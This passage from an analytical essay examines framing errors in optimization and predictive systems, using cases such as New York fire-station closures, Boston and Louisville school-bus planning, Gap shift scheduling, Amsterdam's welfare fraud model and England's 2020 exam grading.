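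An agency that aims to serve those in greatest need can rank people by risk without making a framing error, even if it prevents fewer bad outcomes in total. But it needs to estimate the risk each person would face without help, because risk estimated from past practice will look low for people the agency has been helping successfully. It also needs to offer help that benefits those in greatest need.

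For an agency with that purpose, individual predictions are worth more than the Wisconsin study's main comparison suggests. Of every 1,000 pupils the full model listed using individual scores, 390 did not graduate on time, compared with 320 on the school-based list. The state would need at least 1,220 places to reach 390 such pupils with the school-based list, since pupils further down the list are at lower risk. Individual scores are then worthwhile if collecting the data costs less than adding 220 places for every 1,000.

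Scores can also rank the people most at risk in the wrong order. Among Wisconsin pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80 per cent, the system gave white pupils about a 35 per cent chance of graduating and other pupils about 60 per cent. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would have reached the white pupils before the others, although both groups were at equal risk. This is an error of prediction, which better calibration could fix.

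### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think the problem goes well beyond particular systems. They use the term "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts people's futures as a basis for decisions about them. They collected 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages and examined eight in detail, including Allegheny County's child-welfare tool and software that predicts which students will drop out.

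"Against Predictive Optimization" makes seven criticisms of using predictions about individuals to make decisions about them. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target may be a poor proxy, and the training data may not match the people the system is used on. Social outcomes are hard to predict, error rates differ between groups in ways that no adjustment can fully remove, people cannot easily contest a decision, and some will change their behaviour to get a better score. The first two criticisms are about framing errors, but most of the others would also apply to a well-framed system.

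Wang and colleagues found evidence for every criticism in all eight cases, and argued that developers should have to show that a system avoids these faults before anyone uses it. But the evidence is uneven. For a tool that prices life insurance risk, the evidence for all seven criticisms is partial or circumstantial, which can mean it comes from a similar product or the researchers' own reasoning. They also chose the eight cases for their importance and documentation, so the cases cannot show how often such systems fail. In the 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", whereas in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they wrote that these concerns cause it to fail on its own terms.

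Part of the paper answers an earlier argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, and carrying one does not affect the weather. Their main example was hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is largely wasted on a patient who dies soon after it. They estimated that giving the operations planned for the tenth of patients at highest risk of dying to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile operations.

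Wang and colleagues reply that postponing joint replacements for patients predicted to die early would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, and that the model does not show who would gain most from a new joint. Both objections are fair, but the total number of operations would stay the same, so other patients would receive surgery in their place. Early death limits how much a patient can benefit from surgery, so predicting it helps a surgeon estimate that benefit. Predicting that a student will drop out does not help a school estimate how much the student would benefit from support.

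Another defence of prediction compares it with the rules it replaces. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that officials who write eligibility rules rarely state their goals precisely or test the results, and that organized groups can get their favoured category added. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that governments could test their rules, and that simple scoring formulas can be about as accurate as machine learning. They also see merit in broad categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave health workers early access partly in recognition of the risks they had taken, a reason that a ranking by predicted risk of death would have excluded. The public could understand and debate that choice.

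The Wisconsin and New York studies count against the strongest form of the critique, because Wisconsin's system predicted a social outcome well enough to sort pupils and New York's best policy was built on a prediction. Systems that estimate benefit are also open to the other criticisms. A proposed score for allocating kidneys by the years of life they would add failed partly because it would have ranked the longer-lived of two patients lower about 32 per cent of the time. Staff may also disregard such estimates. In a large pilot cited by Liu and colleagues, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the employment programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker.

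The demand that developers justify their systems is better supported than the claim that such systems fail in general. After ten years of accurate predictions in Wisconsin, it was still unclear whether the warnings had helped anyone. An agency that ranks people by risk will not find out whether its help works unless it compares the people it helps with similar people it does not. Wang and colleagues recommend, among other alternatives, a partial lottery, in which an agency sets a minimum standard of need and draws at random among the people who meet it. Because chance decides who gets a place, the agency can later compare winners with losers to see whom the help benefited.

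## What went wrong when routes, rosters and response times were optimized?

Planners can choose the wrong thing to count even when they optimize bus routes, fire stations and shop shifts, as four well-known cases from New York, Boston, Louisville and the clothing chain Gap show. These systems look easier to optimize than medical care or schooling because minutes, miles and working hours are easy to count. The cases also show how hard it is to separate a framing error from bad data, late delivery and bad luck.

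### Fire stations in New York

In the late 1960s New York had more and more fires and little money to fight them. The city asked RAND to help decide how many fire companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck) it needed and where to put them. This work predates modern AI. RAND's models were short formulas and a computer simulation, and city officials made the decisions.

The goal was to save lives and property, but the main measure was travel time, a proxy similar to the one ambulance planners use. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, found that the average distance to a fire is roughly k√(A/n), where A is the region's area, n is the number of places engines can start from, and k depends on the streets. Each station covers an area of A/n, and the distance across an area grows with its square root, so halving the distance takes four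 times as many stations.

Two further papers estimated travel times from distances. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* accounted for engines already out at a fire by replacing n, the number of engines, with n − λS, where λ is the number of alarms an hour and S is the total engine-hours each alarm requires. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* found that on short trips the time grows only with the square root of the distance, because the engine is speeding up or slowing down the whole way.

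Under these rules together, closing a station appears to add little to response times. Suppose a district has ten engines and six alarms an hour, and each alarm occupies one engine for half an hour. On average, three engines are busy and seven are free. If the city removes two engines, an average of five are free. The average travel distance then rises by 18 per cent, but the time for a short trip rises by only 9 per cent, or about 16 seconds on a three-minute trip.

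The calculation treats the alarm rate as fixed. If slower responses let fires spread and alarms rise to nine an hour, only 3.5 engines are free on average and the trip takes 19 per cent longer than at the start. The formula is correct for any alarm rate someone enters, but it does not predict how closing stations will change that rate.

The travel-time paper says that recent changes in the number and location of the city's fire engines were based partly on its analysis. Between 1972 and 1976 the city closed or moved dozens of fire companies, many of them in poor districts with frequent fires. In *The Fires* (2010), Joe Flood blames RAND's models for much of what followed. He reports that seven census tracts in the Bronx lost more than 97 per cent of their buildings to fire and abandonment between 1970 and 1980. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argue that the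 cuts let fires spread from block to block, drove people out of their homes and damaged public health across the city.

*Fire Department Performance Management*, an article on the fire officers' union website, repeats a list of objections to RAND's models. The most important is that RAND judged plans by calculated travel time instead of by records of deaths, injuries, property damage and the crews' workload. Another is that RAND checked its models only against its own simulation, which seems too strong, since Kolesar and Blum also used real measurements and the study of travel times included a field experiment. That experiment found that traffic and time of day hardly affected an engine's speed, which Flood thought absurd for New York. If Flood is right, the finding was an error of prediction.

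RAND eventually studied damage in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which used records of 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970 to relate damage to the distance the first company travelled. The study estimated that only 3 to 7 per cent of fires were already serious when the fire department sent the engines, so in most cases there was still a lot to save. This was the right sort of evidence for judging whether travel time was a good proxy, but RAND published it after most of the closures.

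The modellers have a reasonable defence. Green and Kolesar later described the work as an early success in putting research into practice, and noted that many other cities adopted the models. New York nearly went bankrupt in 1975 and would have cut its fire service even without a formula. Landlords were also abandoning buildings, and some were burning them for the insurance. Flood's figure for the Bronx combines fire with abandonment, so it can't show how many buildings the closed fire companies would have saved.

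Perfect optimization would have given the city the shortest travel times possible with its remaining fire companies, but it would still have left out crews' exhaustion and any tendency of fires to lead to more fires. The problem was therefore framed wrongly, though how much of the destruction this error caused is unknown.

### School start times in Boston

Boston's school buses were expensive, and many of its teenagers started school very early. A district can save money by staggering start times, because one bus can then serve more than one school. In 2016 the district held a national competition to find better routes, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the team's routing algorithm cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017, and the district used it again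 the next year.

The trouble came when the district asked the team to choose start times as well. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, describe the method. In simplified form, it picks a start time t for each school s so as to minimize

Σ c(s, t) + Σ q(s, t, s′, t′)

The first sum adds a penalty for each school's own time, for example if a high school starts too early or an elementary school finishes too late. The second estimates how much the times of each pair of schools add to the cost of the buses. If two neighbouring schools both start at 8:30, they need separate buses, but if one moves to 7:30 they can share.

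The result met the district's own aims very well, since the share of secondary pupils starting at 8:00 or later would have risen from 27 to 94 per cent. But about 85 per cent of schools would have had to change their start times, and many elementary schools would have started at 7:15. After the district announced the new times in December 2017, parents protested that they could not rearrange their jobs and child care, and the superintendent withdrew the plan within about two weeks.

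Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive, an education news site, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." He was partly right. Parents whose children would have gained had less reason to protest, and the old timetable also harmed the teenagers who got too little sleep. The school committee had voted unanimously for the policy behind the plan. In *The Boston Globe*, Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union and Joi Ito of MIT defended the algorithm, arguing that it had done what officials asked.

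That defence of the algorithm also shows why this was a framing error. A better solver would have found a slightly cheaper timetable that families would have rejected just as fast. Any weight the formulation gave to disruption was too small to keep nearly every school from changing its hours at once. But the plan never took effect, so nobody knows whether Boston's children would have been better or worse off under it. No formula could have settled the part of the dispute that was about whose interests should count most.

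San Francisco later used similar methods and kept the result. Delarue and Martin, working with Zhen Lian, gave officials a fast program that let them try out many timetables, see what each would cost and change their requirements. In August 2021 the district changed the times of all 133 schools, saving more than $5 million a year on transport, so changing nearly every school's times at once can succeed. The main difference may have been that officials worked through the compromises themselves before announcing anything, though the two cities also differ in other ways, including how many children ride the bus. Bertsimas and Delarue's *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* describes another case in which a district compared the costs of several scenarios before assigning pupils to schools for the summer of 2021.

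### School buses in Louisville

The Boston project made the MIT team well known. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says dozens of policymakers approached the team, which led to new routing software from Dynamic Ideas, a company Bertsimas had started. In 2021 Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, hired the firm, by then known as AlphaRoute, to redesign its start times and bus routes.

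The district finished the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes, but staff expected to have only about 550 drivers in August 2023. The most detailed account of what happened next is an audit the district commissioned, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*. The district told AlphaRoute that its main objective was to increase efficiency "in order to improve student experience", with later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In its notes, AlphaRoute recorded this as "reduce bus count", plus some rules about which schools to move.

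The auditors complain that this ignored crowding and long rides. They are only half right about crowding, since AlphaRoute also lowered the maximum load from 66 pupils to 60 for middle schools and 55 for high schools. But it changed several other settings in ways that made a small fleet look more feasible:

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
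| Extra time for each pupil | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The district was unsure of most of these answers and put question marks after three of them, but they affect whether buses can keep to schedule. On a run with 12 stops and 48 pupils, boarding takes 20 minutes by the district's figures (12 × 60 seconds plus 48 × 10 seconds) and 10 minutes by AlphaRoute's. Most buses in the new plan had three runs each morning. If the district was right, a bus with three runs like this would be half an hour behind schedule by the end of the third.

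School began on 9 August 2023. GPS data showed that 68 per cent of recorded morning arrivals came after the opening bell. The figure was 45 per cent at schools that started at 7:40 and 82 per cent at those that started at 9:40, which is consistent with delays building up from run to run. The auditors warn that the GPS data may include some false alarms, but not enough to change the overall pattern. In the afternoon, one arrival in six came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Local television station WDRB reported that some children got home at nearly 10 p.m. The district then cancelled school for a week.

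Much of this was bad execution. According to the audit, AlphaRoute's plan left out most of the pupils at two schools and gave no stops to about 1,500 others whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools. The final routes arrived around 17 July, although the district had expected to start reviewing routes in March. A handful of senior staff had run the project without the transport department, whose coordinators found problems as soon as they saw the routes. District leaders went ahead even though, several days before term, they had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

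AlphaRoute disputes much of this. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) reports that the company told the board it had delivered a finished product in May, and that the district then asked for a new one based on new data. AlphaRoute also accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest, because Prismatic advises districts on bus routes too. Prismatic stands by its findings.

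AlphaRoute's main defence was that the district had added about 5,000 stops to its routes without updating the travel times. The number of stops did rise, from 33,363 to 38,389. But Prismatic estimated how many stops the district had to add to fix particular faults in AlphaRoute's plan, such as missing pupils and unsafe crossings, and its estimates total 5,018. These estimates are rough and some may overlap, and neither side could say exactly why each stop was added, but the estimates suggest that most of the extra stops were repairs. Not updating the timetable afterwards was a separate mistake.

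Even if the plan had included every pupil and every bus had run to schedule, buses could still have collected children up to 40 minutes after dismissal. Nearly a quarter of the afternoon assignments sent one bus to two or more schools that finished at the same time, so it could not be punctual at every school. Children who relied on school breakfast would have had five minutes to eat it. And 28 of the district's 62 middle and high schools would still have started before 8:30, the earliest time paediatricians recommend. These are framing errors because the district wanted to improve pupils' experience, but the district shares the blame. It had agreed to the 40-minute allowance, down from 55 minutes before, though some staff said they had meant it only for exceptional cases.

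The number of buses also didn't show how far they drove. To get more use out of each bus, AlphaRoute gave most buses different routes in the morning and afternoon, and it made much less use of depots, where children change buses. Between December 2022 and December 2023, the fleet's monthly mileage rose by 45 per cent, from about 687,000 to 999,000 miles. With roughly a quarter fewer routes, each bus was driving nearly twice as far. Some of the increase came from transporting pupils who had stayed at their old schools, and a district short of drivers might reasonably accept more miles. But some drivers were working 12-hour days, which makes drivers harder to retain.

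The system boundary was also too narrow, because the routing software had to take as given a new school choice plan that the district introduced the same month. Staff estimated that the plan would need about 100 more routes, and AlphaRoute estimated 125. Nobody told the school board these figures before it voted, so it had no chance to ask whether the district could offer more choice with fewer drivers.

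The planners also did not use good data on who rode the bus. They planned for all of the nearly 63,000 eligible pupils, but drivers counted about 51,000 riders that December. (Some families may have given up on the buses by then, but the state's figure for the previous year was similar.) Anne Arundel County in Maryland has about as many eligible pupils spread over a larger area. It checked actual ridership, assigned more children to some buses than there were seats, and managed with 519 buses and three simple start times. Jefferson County needed 554 buses in the morning and 564 in the afternoon. This is only one comparison, and the two counties' roads and school choices differ, but it suggests that better data might have let Jefferson County run fewer buses without such tight timings.

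The superintendent accepted the audit's transport recommendations, and in 2024 the district stopped busing pupils to its magnet schools, which draw children from across the county. That made the routing problem easier by leaving families to arrange some of the transport. *Kentucky School Bus Drivers Rehearse 640 Routes Ahead of New School Year* (Acevedo, August 2026) describes preparations that are almost certainly Jefferson County's, judging by the number of routes. If so, the district now runs more routes than in the 2023 plan but fewer than before it, though the number of routes doesn't show whether children get to school on time. Rehearsal addresses one of the failures of 2023, when drivers had little time to learn unfamiliar routes.

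### Shifts at Gap

Shops can see every week what they pay for staff hours, but it is much harder to see the sales they lose when customers can't find anyone to help. Many retailers therefore use software to match staff closely to expected demand. The Center for WorkLife Law's *Stable Scheduling Study* (2018) compares this to keeping as little stock as possible. If it rains and few customers come, the manager sends people home. Workers may learn their hours only a few days ahead, and the hours change every week.

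At Gap, head office set each shop's weekly budget of labour hours, mainly from a sales forecast, and software assigned those hours to whoever was available. Managers who went over budget could expect an email to the whole district with their shop highlighted in red. The software did not account for workers' skill or experience, or for how unstable hours might affect how well they worked or how long they stayed.

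In *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) tested an alternative in 28 shops around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Nineteen shops received more stable schedules and nine served as a comparison group. The researchers assigned 25 shops at random and kept the other three, which came from an earlier trial, in the stable-schedule group. Managers in the 19 shops tried to keep shifts at the same times each week and promised some staff at least 20 hours. Workers could swap shifts through an app. Thirteen of the shops also got one or two extra people for four hours a day, at times when the data suggested they were losing sales.

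Their first report put the rise in median sales at 7 per cent, worth an estimated $2.9 million over 35 weeks. The extra staff cost $31,200. The peer-reviewed version, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, compares shops by the group they were assigned to, whether or not the managers did what they had promised. It finds that sales rose by only 3.3 per cent, while labour fell by 1.8 per cent and sales per hour of labour rose by 5.1 per cent. The later figures are safer to use, but the gain was probably still far larger than the cost. If the extra sales were worth half the original estimate, and Gap kept a third of that after paying for the clothes, it would have made nearly $500,000, before counting managers' time and any new software.

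The most interesting result is that the shops sold more with fewer hours of labour. The gain did not come from extra staffing, so the old system was not getting the most out of the hours Gap already paid for. The researchers think that staff put in more effort and found it easier to work their shifts. Shops that changed also kept more of their experienced salespeople, although overall staff turnover did not change.

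Changes in the number of customers explained only 30 per cent of the weekly variation in payroll hours, so a retailer could not blame unstable hours on unpredictable customers alone. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed promotions, deliveries and executives' visits at short notice. One manager spent 70 hours of staff time preparing for a visit that never happened. Earlier notice would have helped even with the old objective, so part of the problem was poor information.

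The other problems would have remained even if the optimization had been perfect. Even with an exact forecast of every customer, software that matched hours to demand would still have changed people's shifts each week and treated a new recruit as equal to someone with five years' experience. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* makes the general point that shops use these schedules to save on labour, but the schedules may harm the shops in ways they do not see.

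The results call for caution because the experiment covered only one company, and the managers had volunteered. For a worker with average experience, the week-to-week variation in hours fell by only about 4 per cent. Another experiment would help confirm that such a small change can raise sales so much. The shops adopted several practices at once, so nobody can say which one worked. All the shops, including the nine used for comparison, had also just started giving two weeks' notice of shifts and stopped using on-call shifts, so the experiment did not measure the benefit of those changes. The benefit to staff was also unclear, since most did not get more hours and, on average, staff worked slightly fewer hours than scheduled.

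### What failed cases can and cannot show

The New York, Boston and Louisville cases are well known because something went wrong in public, so they are a poor guide to how often optimization fails. Nor can they show that a narrow objective makes failure more likely. Suppose 900 projects have a narrow objective and 100 have a broad one, and a tenth of each group fails. The failure rate is the same in both groups, but 90 of the 100 failures had a narrow objective, so someone who studied only the failures might wrongly conclude that narrow objectives are riskier. Assessing the risk also requires looking at projects that went well, such as Boston's bus routes, San Francisco's timetable and Anne Arundel's buses, although few people write long reports about them.

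Hindsight and self-interest can also distort accounts of a failure. Once the buses have failed, odd settings in a spreadsheet look like warnings, and the people involved have jobs and reputations to protect. Prismatic had to rely on memory for many decisions because few staff had kept notes. The strongest evidence in such cases is what people wrote down beforehand. In Louisville, the district's stated aim and AlphaRoute's "reduce bus count" appear in the same planning document, written long before the first day of school.

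A failed case can show how a framing error works in practice and prove that capable people can make one. The MIT team in Boston was among the best in its field, and its routing worked. One case is also enough to disprove a general claim, such as the claim that a plan that needs fewer buses must also mean less driving.

Gap's error was the hidden kind that Kimball described. It caused no sudden failure or public outcry, but the company's shops were losing sales every week under a scheduling system that most retailers considered normal. The loss became visible only because 19 shops changed their schedules and could be compared with nine that did not.

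## Is there a right problem when people disagree about the goal?

Saying that someone solved the wrong problem implies that there was a right one. This is easy to accept when there is one client with one purpose, like the engineer in Kimball's story who wanted to describe some particles. But public agencies serve people who want different things. The parents who protested against Boston's new school hours had different interests from the teenagers who would have slept longer. When people disagree about the goal, a critic who says an agency solved the wrong problem may only mean that it chose a problem other people wanted solved.

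### Wicked problems

The best-known form of this objection comes from *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber, both at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper distinguishes tame problems from wicked ones. A problem is tame, like an equation or chess puzzle, if everyone can agree on what it is and recognize a solution. Rittel and Webber called problems such as poverty and street crime wicked, meaning tricky rather than evil.

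Several of the ten features they listed matter for optimization. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because people describe it according to the remedy they have in mind. Someone who blames street crime on too few police will want to count patrols, and someone who blames unemployment will want to count jobs. There is no complete list of possible solutions, so any set of choices given to an optimizer reflects somebody's judgement. People judge solutions as better or worse, not true or false, according to their own interests and values. Trial and error also has lasting consequences, since a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then restore the neighbourhood that was there.

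Rittel and Webber thought that choosing the measure of performance and the permitted solutions was the wicked part of an optimization problem, and probably more important than finding the optimum. In ambulance planning, the wicked part is deciding how many lives a city should give up to guarantee service to remote districts, while the tame part is finding which nine of sixteen station sites save the most lives.

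If they are right, there is often no single correct formulation for an analyst to discover. But some formulations can still be worse than others, and a few can be bad for everybody.

### How a formulation can still be wrong

Suppose passengers and taxpayers each score three bus plans out of 100. Plan A gets 60 from passengers and 40 from taxpayers, plan B gets 40 and 60, and plan C gets 35 from both. A formulation that selects C is wrong whichever group's interests matter more, because both groups score C lowest. Gap's scheduling system was close to this case, because it reduced the company's sales and did not give staff stable hours. Louisville's bus plan fell short of the school district's own written aims. The sponsor's own standards are enough to show the error in cases like these.

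This reply does not help anyone choose between A and B. It also gets weaker as the number of people grows, because fewer plans are worse for all of them. LaCroix makes a related point about "human values". As a group grows, its members share fewer preferences, until only abstractions such as justice and welfare remain, and these are too vague to serve as an objective.

Mitroff saw disagreement as a way to find errors of the third kind. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a 1972 paper he co-wrote, recommends setting opposing views of a problem against each other to reduce these errors. It argues that no other method at the time both made productive use of conflict over values and gave some assurance that the list of candidate problems was reasonably complete. Several later methods of structured disagreement are based on the same idea. Disagreement can help because the people an omission would harm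 are often the first to notice it, as Boston's parents did with child care. But it may not show how much weight the omitted concern deserves, and everyone involved may overlook the same thing.

Others conclude that the choice is political. Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about what counts as safe or ethical behaviour in a social setting. They want developers to create channels for affected people to take part in the decision, and they regard this deliberation as a goal of AI safety in its own right. De Unánue and Sobrino propose that data scientists set out the options and their consequences, while "the stakeholder" chooses the objective and the fairness criteria and revisits them as the system changes the world around it. Their proposal does not settle which stakeholder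 should choose when a city and its benefit claimants disagree.

LaCroix's 2026 paper centres on this question. LaCroix borrows from economics the idea of a principal, someone who delegates a task to an agent, and describes three ways an AI system can be misaligned. Its formal objective may not match the real goal, people may be unable to check what it is doing, or it may serve some principals at the expense of others. Predictive policing can involve all three. Software meant to reduce crime learns from arrest records, which largely reflect where police have patrolled. It then sends more patrols to the same places, leading to more arrests there. The residents have the least access to the model and the least power to correct it. A system can therefore be well aligned with the goals of the agency that runs it but badly aligned with those of the people it affects.

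Researchers can show that a formulation is badly wrong without fully defining the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues had no complete definition of health, yet they showed that predicted cost understated the needs of Black patients. LaCroix also argues that measuring misalignment is impossible in principle when the objective is complex enough, which is too strong if it means that nobody can detect such errors.

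### Screening welfare applicants in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check project is an example of engineers improving a system whose purpose is in dispute. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government fell in 2021 over a scandal in which authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefits fraud.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the person's home unannounced. The city meant its Smart Check model to replace the caseworker's initial check. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. The model used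 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, to calculate a risk score and flagged anyone above 0.56.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. "Everyone was against it," one member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, saying the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers responded by removing variables such as age, which the council had called discriminatory, but this did not address its objection to scoring applicants at all.

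Caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of people. If that rate and the 3 per cent fraud rate applied to 1,600 applications, caseworkers would send about 112 to investigators, and about 48 of the 1,600 would be fraudulent. A model that identified fraud perfectly would spare about 64 people a needless investigation, but the city would have to score all 1,600 applicants to use it. Better data could improve these estimates, but the city would still have to judge whether sparing those people justified scoring everyone.

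### Choosing a definition of fairness

The engineers also had to decide what an unbiased model was. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the first version that give different answers depending on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
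| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, the reliability of a flag. The city chose to equalize the share of applicants wrongly flagged, because needless investigations do harm and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. Someone who thought a flag should be equally reliable for everyone would have chosen the last measure and concluded that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants.

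A model usually cannot satisfy both standards. The share of applicants wrongly flagged is the share flagged times the share of flags that are wrong. If a model flags 35 per cent of one group and 53 per cent of another, and wrongly flags 14 per cent of each, then 40 per cent of the flags in the first group are wrong, but only 26 per cent in the second. An agency can measure such a gap, but it cannot determine from evidence alone which kind of equality to prefer.

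To meet its chosen standard, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases with real errors, for instance, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. In tests, most of the bias by nationality disappeared, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as did a gap between parents and people without children.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

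In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. This reversed the bias in the first version. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance of finding an application that needed one barely changed. It suspected the threshold was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

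Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research on the city, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. More evidence could settle this conflict, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

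In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. The city had expected the system to save €2.4 million a year. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the system, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The pilot failed by the city's own standards, mainly because its predictions were poor. A perfect Smart Check would have flagged only applications with real errors, as the city wanted, but the Participation Council would still have objected to it. The framing was therefore defensible given the city's purpose but not the council's. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, told reporters, "We are being seduced by technological solutions for the wrong problems." He suggested looking instead for people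 who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That system could use much of the same data and many of the same methods for a purpose the council might have supported.

Stopping did not produce a fair process either. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that stopping was "a bit like no decision". He had a point, because the official reason for stopping was the risk of bias, and the city had still not decided, as a matter of policy, whether to profile welfare applicants at all. One of its welfare advisers did later say that the city would not use AI to evaluate them again.

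### Exam grades in England

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19. The Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* told the head of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to ensure as far as possible that the distribution of grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Universities and employers rely on grades meaning much the same from one year to the next, while pupils mostly care whether their own grade reflects their work.

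Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have earned and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) shows that the teachers' grades were generous. At A level, the exams that decide most university places, those grades would have raised the share of A* results from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 per cent.

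Ofqual therefore used a statistical model. For each school and subject, it predicted how many pupils would get each grade, based on the school's past results and on how this year's pupils had done in earlier exams compared with previous years' pupils. The exam boards then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose the model predicts two As and no A* for a chemistry class of 20. The top two pupils in the ranking get As. Even if the best pupil would have earned an A* in the exam, that pupil's own work cannot raise the grade.

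The national results were close to the usual pattern, with the share of grades at A or above up by 2.4 percentage points. But Whittaker (2020) reported in *A-level results 2020* that the process had lowered 39.1 per cent of the grades teachers submitted. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. That still left about one in 28 that differed by two grades or more, and a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade.

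Ofqual also had a serious argument about fairness. Some schools had been more generous than others, so without an adjustment a pupil's grade would depend partly on their school's generosity. But the model only partly corrected for this. No statistical method could reliably predict the results of very small groups, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades there. As a result, pupils in small classes were more likely to keep a generous grade than similar pupils in large ones.

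After days of protest, the government gave way. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* records that pupils received their teacher's grade wherever it was higher than the calculated one. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had used similar methods, also went back to teachers' grades. The results were now unfair in a different way. Pupils with cautious teachers competed against pupils with generous ones, and the same grade was easier to get in 2020 than in 2019.

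Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, described a failure that closely resembles a framing error. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, that the approach lost public confidence even when "operating exactly as we had intended it to". He also told MPs that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, according to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair*. Taylor had an interest in blaming the policy, since the minister had chosen it after Ofqual first advised holding socially distanced exams. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), an independent review of all four nations' models, also warned that a model can be "right" and still be unacceptable to the public.

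The objective in the minister's letter was incomplete, because a regulator could match the previous year's national distribution exactly while giving thousands of pupils each other's grades. But many of the individual injustices were prediction errors, since the data could not show how each pupil would have done on the day. Even if a model had predicted every exam result correctly, pupils would still have lost the chance to earn their grade, and some would have considered that unfair.

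### What evidence can settle

Some of the arguments in both cases were about facts. On results day, James Carr reported in Schools Week that poorer pupils were more likely to have had their grades lowered. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar across social groups. Better-off pupils lost more at A and A*, and poorer pupils lost more at lower grades. Both statements can be true because the answer depends on which grades one counts, as a full table of adjustments by grade and social group would show.

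A full table would not settle whether the results were fair. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that regulators tested whether the gaps between groups had widened, and found that they had not. That test uses the existing gaps as its baseline. Someone who thinks a bright pupil at a historically weak school should not be marked down because of the school's past results will reject that baseline, even if the gaps have not widened.

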